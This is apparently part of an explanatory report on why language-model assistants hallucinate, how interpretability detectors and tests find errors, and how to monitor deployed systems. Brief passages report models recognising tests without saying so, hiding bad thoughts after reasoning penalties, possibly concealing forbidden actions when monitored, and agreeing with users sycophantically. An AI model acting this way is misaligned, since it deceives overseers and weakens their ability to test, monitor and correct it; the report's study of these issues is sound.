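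The mechanism could help explain why models often declined to answer Fan and colleagues' short questions about papers or artworks that did not exist, but guessed about obscure real ones. A real name may be just familiar enough to suppress the refusal. Nobody has tested this on those questions. The retailer should still include questions about unusual details of its best-known products, because the assistant may be more likely to guess about these than about products it doesn't recognize.

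### When stored knowledge outweighs the page

The returns question involves a different mechanism, since the answer was in the prompt. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations that occur even though the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. They examined Llama 2 7B's attention heads, which can copy information from earlier text, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and store much of what the model learned in training.

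The score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from these parts. Suppose attention heads add 3 to the score of "14", which is on the page, while feed-forward layers add 2 to the score of "30", a common return period in training text. Ignoring other tokens, the model writes "14" with a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. If the feed-forward layers add 4 instead, the probability falls to 27%. A fairly small shift can therefore change which answer is most likely. Even in the first case, where "14" has the higher score, the model writes "30" in about a quarter of attempts.

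Sun and colleagues measured each contribution separately:

- **Use of the supplied text:** For each attention head, they took the 10% of supplied tokens that received the most attention and compared their average vector with the vector of the token being written.
- **Use of stored knowledge:** For each feed-forward layer, they compared the model's predicted next tokens before and after the layer. A large change means that the layer added a lot.

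Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher for using the supplied text in responses without hallucinations than in hallucinated ones. In hallucinated responses, the later feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge. The attention heads often found the right text, and losing the information while generating the answer was a more common problem than failing to find it. It can therefore be misleading to say that the model ignored the text.

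The researchers tested for causation by disturbing the attention heads that copy text and amplifying the feed-forward layers they suspected. Both changes reduced the model's ability to predict truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. This shows that these parts matter for truthful answers, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the original hallucinations, because the test measured the probability of existing responses and did not count new errors.

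Sun and colleagues also tried a correction. When their score for a token suggests a hallucination, the software strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. But the method was designed for accurate documents. If the prompt contained last year's returns page, the method would probably make the model repeat the outdated rule more reliably.

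The tools used on Claude 3.5 Haiku would not have answered the retailer's question either. Lindsey and colleagues took the model's attention patterns as given and explained only the computation between them. Their graphs can show how information from a passage contributed to an answer, but not why the model attended to that passage rather than another.

### Detectors that read activations

A detector can use a model's activations to predict errors without fully explaining those errors. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from answers that people or software have graded. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in Gemma 2B, apparently representing uncertainty, that predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong with an AUC of 0.73 before the model wrote any of it.

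Sun and colleagues compared their detector with probes and with methods that use only the text. The table gives some of their AUC scores on the RAGTruth and Dolly data sets. SAPLMA and SEP are probes, and RAGAS compares an answer's text with the documents.

| Detector | Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B, Dolly | Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
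| SEP | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| RAGAS | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On Llama 3 8B, both probes fell from about 0.7 on RAGTruth to chance level on Dolly, while ReDeEP's scores showed no such drop. A detector that scores well on one dataset may therefore score poorly on another. But the table can't establish how well a detector transfers in general, because that depends on its training data. A buyer should ask for scores on a domain that the developer excluded from training.

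A detector with an AUC of 0.73 also can't catch most errors without raising many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about half of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would catch 40 of them and also flag about 460 right answers. A detector with an AUC of 0.84 would still flag about 270 right answers to catch the same 40 errors.

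Detectors from 2026 try to locate the error within an answer. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, start from the idea that retrieved documents should affect a supported token more than an invented one:

1. A model processes the question and the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without.
2. For each token of the answer, the software subtracts one internal vector from the other: Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents).
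3. It also estimates how much of this change came through earlier parts of the answer. If the answer has already given the 14-day limit, a later sentence can rely on that without returning to the page.
4. A trained classifier turns both results into a hallucination score for each token.
5. The software smooths the scores, since invented text usually runs over several tokens in a row.

*CORTEX* outperformed five other detectors on two data sets with each of three open models. The training examples came from the same data sets, so these results apply to new questions similar to those used in training. GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in one data set, so its labels are a rough standard for judging single tokens.

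*CORTEX* also works for a company that has no access to its model's weights, because a separate open model can process the finished answer. The activations then come from the open model, so they can indicate that the documents don't support "30 days" but can't show why the rented model wrote it. Used this way, *CORTEX* is another check on the output, like those that compare an answer with its source.

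In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace how much each part of an answer depends on the supplied text and on what the model has already written. Hallucinated parts depended more on the model's own earlier text. This finding fits Fan and colleagues' explanation that models build on their own mistakes in long conversations, but the evidence comes from older Llama models and single answers.

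Explanations of a model's activity need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recall a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Several methods for explaining models, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A team that believes it has found a "returns policy" feature should run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If a similar feature appears there, the finding is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

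### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

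Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. Such confirmation is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a fluent description could be false.

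Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are proving practical and that Anthropic bases monitors of its deployed models on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a related tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The main change is that it discards groups of activations that give poor results, and it also filters out spurious words.

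The retailer mostly can't use these tools unless it runs an open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for some popular open models. A description such as "expects a 30-day period" could suggest where to look, but the team would still need to test it, for example by changing the page and running the question again.

### Whether stated reasoning shows what determined the answer

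Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what a model computes, and their medical examples show how hard this is to judge. In one example, the explanation matched the computation. The model received a pregnant patient's symptoms and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model asked instead about loss of appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis.

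In another example, the model asked a breathless patient about chest pain and explained afterwards that this symptom could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. The researchers could not tell whether that danger had influenced its choice of question. The two explanations read equally well, so a doctor who saw only the text could not have told which one was supported by evidence.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic describes an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. Training can make the problem worse. Henry cites an OpenAI study in which penalizing bad thoughts in written reasoning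 taught models to hide them.

Even an accurate statement by a model may not describe what determines its action. Claude Code reported conflicts between an instruction file and the code, but a reader could not have predicted from those reports that it would usually follow the file.

A cited source can support a claim without having influenced it, because software can find the source after the model has written the claim. Magesh and colleagues suspected Westlaw's tool of adding citations this way, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues openly did so with medical guidelines.

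A citation added after the model has answered is fine for a customer who wants to know the return period, as long as the page is current and supports the answer, but it misleads an engineer who wants to know where the answer came from. If the model produced "14 days" from memory and the software then found a matching page, the citation will look correct until the policy changes, when the model may keep answering "14 days".

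Without access to the model's weights, the retailer can still test whether the assistant uses the page. It changes "14 days" to "17 days" in a test copy, so that the new answer can't come from memory, and asks the question 20 times. If the assistant answers "17 days" every time, it is using the page. If it answers "14 days" in 12 of the 20 runs, it often relies on something else, such as its training or another copy of the policy in the prompt. The team should search the prompt for other copies before attributing the error to the model. An unusual number may also make the model less likely to follow the page than a normal policy change would, so it is worth trying a few values.

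### Does opacity cause the failures?

Many cases of hallucination and drift persist in working systems for reasons other than our inability to see how models reach their answers.

| Failure | What ordinary records show | What they leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the returns page | The page is absent from the search results | Nothing about the model |
| A cache returns an expired answer | The age and source of the stored answer | Nothing about the model, which never ran |
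| Compaction removes a rule | The rule is absent from the new context | Why the summary left it out |
| The answer contradicts a page in the prompt | The model received the page | Why it didn't use the page |
| An agent breaks a rule it has just written down | The rule was in the context | Why the agent broke it |
| The model guesses instead of declining | No document contained the answer | Why it didn't decline this time |

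In the first two cases, the team can find and fix the cause without knowing anything about the model's internals. If such failures persist, it is probably because nobody has looked at the logs or corrected the collection. Compaction is similar in practice, since the team can restore a missing rule without knowing why the summary omitted it.

Being unable to see inside the model matters more in the last three cases. The team can use logs to confirm that no page or rule was missing, but not to tell whether the model lost information from the page, gave more weight to its training, or misread a sentence. Each explanation may call for a different remedy, so the team has to try several. It also can't easily predict which other questions the model will get wrong in the same way.

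Even here, opacity does not cause the error. An old-fashioned returns program with 30 days written into its code would give every customer the wrong answer, and being able to read the code would only help a programmer find the fault quickly. Lindsey and colleagues have a fairly good explanation of the Karpathy mistake, but the explanation did not correct the model. Steering would not be an easy fix either, because the feature that makes a model decline questions about unknown people also made it decline one about a famous player.

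### Whether testing outcomes is enough

If a company can fix many failures without understanding the model's internals, it might reasonably ask whether it needs to understand them. The retailer cares how often customers get wrong answers, and it can measure that directly. If 3,000 independent, representative questions produce no false refund promise, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, whatever happens inside the model. A convincing account of a few internal features doesn't provide a failure rate.

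The limit applies only to the conditions that the test covered. Suppose 1% of next year's questions concern a new trade-in programme, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. These questions alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, five times the limit from the test. A larger sample of this year's questions would not have revealed the problem, but knowing when the model follows its training instead of a supplied page might have, because new trade-in rules can conflict with that training.

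Tests can also be less reliable when a model recognizes them. Henry quotes the physicist Barak Shoshany's argument that testing can't guarantee a model has acquired the desired goals, especially if it behaves differently when monitored. Henry adds that in such a case no number of passed tests proves anything. That claim is too strong for the retailer's purpose, because a model that suspects a test may hide a forbidden action, but the suspicion doesn't help it correct a return period it would otherwise get wrong. The problem is more serious for agents that can issue refunds or change code. Tests are harder to recognize when they use real requests and the same tools and surroundings as normal use.

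Inspecting the model's internals can't yet make up for what tests miss. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Like the test, a detector trained on this year's answers may fail on trade-in questions because it hasn't covered them.

At present, internal evidence is most useful for suggesting conditions to test. The Karpathy example suggests asking about obscure details of familiar products, and *ReDeEP* suggests changing a page so that it contradicts what the model probably learned in training. The retailer can run both tests on a rented model. If it runs an open model, it can also train a detector on graded answers about returns and deliveries, then test the detector on warranty questions left out of the training data. If accuracy drops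 sharply on those questions, the retailer can't rely on the detector for the trade-in programme either.

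## Watching a system in use and combining safeguards

Once the retailer's assistant is live, customers ask about products the tests didn't cover, paste in half an order confirmation, or refer to a promise an employee made on the phone. Records from live use show how often this happens and how the assistant handles it with the documents and software in place. They can also show the consequences, such as a refund the retailer had to honour.

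Live conversations have no answer key, so an error enters the records only if someone notices it. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of answers that could have been wrong. Live records usually lack a comparison group too. If complaints fall in February after a retailer improves its search, the end of the Christmas returns may be the reason. Switching on the new search for a random half of customers would separate its effect from the seasonal one.

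### News answers, court filings and scientific references

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

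The 45% figure includes answers with missing attributions even if every statement in them is true, so it is not a hallucination rate. It also depends heavily on one product, Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but it doesn't seem to have repeated the test with 2026 models.

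The journalists graded sound answers as well as bad ones, so their study can give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known record of invented legal citations, can't be used to calculate one because it doesn't count filings without such errors. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave the total as 129 cases around May 2025. According to the legal data company Vaquill, the total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October.

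Vaquill also counted the US entries that involve a lawyer: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. People representing themselves account for more entries than lawyers do. Only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a professional sanction. In 466 of the 587, nobody has identified the AI tool, so the tracker can't show which products fail most often. Some of the identified tools are sold to lawyers, like those Magesh and colleagues tested.

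A filing appears in the tracker only if someone checks the citation, the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many filings with AI-generated text went unchallenged, or how many contained no errors.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because software can look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, searching for each title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT existed, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the study counted only the increase over that earlier level as hallucination.

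| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the total number of invented references for 2025 was 146,932. Most of the growth was in papers where at most a tenth of the references had no match. Papers whose wording suggested more AI use contained more invented references, which supports the explanation that language models caused the increase. The count covers only titles that don't exist, so it misses real papers cited for claims they never made.

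Most other fields have nothing like a citation index. Zhao and colleagues expect errors in clinical notes and policy memos to be more common and harder to detect, but they did not measure this. A hospital that uses a model to write up consultations could measure its own error rate by having clinicians compare a random sample of notes with recordings. They should count omissions as well as inventions, since a missing allergy can do as much harm as an invented one.

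### What has changed in newer models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the Stanford study that Губайловский reported, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings. They then fitted a trend line to each effect. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

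The finding that language models often invent references is out of date for the best models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they found 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some other recent models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the best current models' fabrication rate as at or near zero.

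This improvement doesn't extend to every kind of hallucination. Invented package names, errors on niche subjects and difficulty following instructions over several turns have lessened but not disappeared. The literature reviews may also be an easy test, because the model can choose papers it knows well. When Topaz and colleagues asked for the one reference missing from a particular passage, models from 2026 often failed.

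The evidence on whether models increasingly agree with users is mixed. Queen and Zou found that praise that follows a user's stated preference has increased, but models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, likewise found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models and found no trend by release date. All of them gave more reasons for a user's initial leaning than against it.

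The retailer should therefore test the two behaviours separately. One test could have a customer challenge a correct answer by insisting that a colleague promised 30 days, and another could have a customer invite praise by saying they love a laptop before asking whether it suits them.

### How incidents can rise while error rates fall

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

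incidents = uses × error rate × share of errors that someone notices and records

An invented example shows how the total can quadruple while models become five times as reliable:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors noticed and recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 500 | 2,000 |

Detection in the courts has probably improved, because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look up citations. A US appeals court cited Charlotin's tracker in a February 2026 decision. Users may also have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that the people who rate models have raised their standards, in which case complaints could increase even if the answers stayed the same.

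Older models can cause most of the errors even if they produce few of the answers. If 90% of answers come from a newer model that is wrong 0.5% of the time and 10% come from an older one that is wrong 20% of the time, the older model produces about 82% of the errors. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that most AI traffic measured by the web hosting company Vercel runs on models less than two months old. But Vercel's customers are software developers, and a person preparing their own lawsuit may well use an older model.

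This year's incidents partly reflect last year's models, because a court may rule months after a filing and a journal may publish a paper a year after someone compiled its references. Research also lags. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared.

Zhao's counts end in August 2025, before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested came out, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Repeating Zhao's count on papers written in late 2026 would show whether the improvement has reached the people who write them. The formula also implies that a drop in complaints to the retailer may only mean that customers have given up complaining.

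### A monitoring procedure

1. **Grade a random sample.** Each month, draw answers at random from all traffic, including cached ones, and have people check them against the current policies. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers a month and customers complain about 12. If reviewers find 6 errors in 300 random answers, the estimated error rate is 2%, or 400 answers a month, with a 95% range of about 180 to 860. The complaints would then reveal only a small fraction of the errors.

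Answers where errors would be costly deserve a larger sample, but the results then need to be weighted by each category's share of traffic. Suppose refund answers make up 5% of traffic and half the sample. If 9 of 150 refund answers and 3 of 150 others are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2%, not the unweighted 12/300, or 4%.

When errors are rare, a few false alarms can distort the measured rate. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found unfaithful citations in 1.0% of the graded answers from GPT-5.6 Luna in one test. At rates this low, a second person should confirm every failure. If a company uses an LLM judge to save time, the judge and the assistant's model should come from different developers. LLM judges favor their own output, and this is one of the three findings that have grown stronger.

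2. **Log what the model received.** Save the question, the exact prompt, the retrieved passages and the answer, together with the versions of the model, documents and instruction files. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. If the log doesn't include the document and its version, such an error looks like a gap in the model's knowledge. The logs will contain customers' data, so they also need access limits and a deletion date.

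3. **Repeat fixed tests after every update, and monthly even without one.** *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked the answer length of 40 models whose versions should not have changed, and only 8 were stable. The answers of one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month. Some of the unstable models had open weights, so changes in how the operator ran them may be responsible. Answer length says little about accuracy, but a sudden change is a reason to rerun the accuracy test.

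Such tests can be cheap. Parikh gives every model the same prompts for a few dollars or less. Parikh grades by exact match where possible. For agents, the software records what the agent did separately from what it said.

The retailer should test a new model before the old one is withdrawn, and save the full outputs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models in one study were unavailable about two months after the measurements. The researchers could repeat most of the analysis only because they had kept 293 raw outputs.

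4. **Record the cause of each failure.** The toolkit that the BBC/EBU published with the news study lists types of fault, such as invented links, wrongly attributed material and an overconfident tone. These labels describe the answer, but a repair also requires the cause. The researchers who lost access to their models had logged some failures as connection errors. The more likely cause was a 60-second limit in their own software, which cut off models that reasoned for longer.

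A useful record of one laptop error might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How it was found | Random sample |
| Answer | "You can return it within 30 days" |
| Evidence in the prompt | Returns page, version 7 (version 8 is current) |
| Cause | The old page was still in the search index |
| Checks it passed | Citation check, because version 7 supports the answer |
| Other answers at risk | 46 answers that used version 7 after the change |
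| Repair | Delete version 7, correct the 46 answers, add the question to the fixed test |

The first field is needed because errors reported in complaints must not be counted in the random sample's error rate. The list of checks that the wrong answer passed shows which safeguards missed the same error.

### How well people catch rare errors

Companies often rely on an employee to read a model's output before it is released. Zhao's data provide some evidence of how well this works when most of the material is sound. Moderators at arXiv use software to help screen submissions. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented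 references remained after the journals' editing and peer review.

Neither process requires anyone to look up every reference, so these figures show how little a general reading catches, not how well a person does when told to search for invented titles. Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. The arXiv papers averaged about 30 references each. If 0.39% of references are invented, a reviewer who looked up ten per paper would find one invented title in about 26 papers, and many people would probably stop checking before then. If 2% of the retailer's answers contain errors, an employee reviewing them reads 49 sound answers for every bad one.

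The retailer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Over several months, it could slip 50 wrong answers into the review queue, at about the rate real errors occur, and remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a customer. If reviewers catch 35, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 81%. Planting many errors at once would be quicker but might make reviewers more alert than usual. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a correct quotation from an outdated page, because obvious mistakes would inflate the catch rate.

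The layout of the review screen may matter too. An employee who sees the answer next to the current policy can compare them at once. If the screen shows a green tick from an automated check, the employee may trust it and miss the same errors the check missed.

### What a second check adds

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors let through 4% together if their misses are independent, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they miss the same errors, 20% get through and the second check adds nothing. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that passes both is

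m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

For two miss rates of 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 lets through 12% of errors.

Misses are usually correlated because some errors are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80% of errors are easy, such as an invented product, and each check misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, such as an accurate quotation from an outdated page, and each check misses 80% of those. Each check then misses 20% of errors overall. Even if two checks are independent for each kind of error, together they miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%. A third check of the same type would lower this only to about 10%.

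A check that misses more errors on its own can be much more useful here. Suppose the second check compares document versions, and misses half of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones. Alone, it misses 42% of errors. Together, the two checks miss 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 3.6%. The retailer should choose a second check by how many of the first one's misses it catches, not by its overall accuracy.

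*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in Charlotin's tracker, is an extreme example of a check that added nothing. When the court questioned the cases the lawyers had cited, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

Different models can be a better check on each other, though their errors are not independent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accepting only those named by at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models making independent mistakes would hardly ever invent the same paper, so the remaining 4.4% is probably mostly shared errors and genuine papers missing from the databases. The rule also discards genuine papers that only one or two models named. It works well for titles because there are so many possible wrong ones, but it would work less well for a return period, where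 several models could easily give the same wrong answer, such as 30 days.

Each added check also brings false alarms. If two checks each independently flag 5% of correct answers, together they flag almost 10%.

To find out how much two checks overlap, the retailer can run 200 answers it knows to be wrong through both. If each check misses 40 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 8 of the same answers. If both miss 26 of the same answers, the checks share a weakness, and reading those 26 should show what kind of evidence a third check needs.
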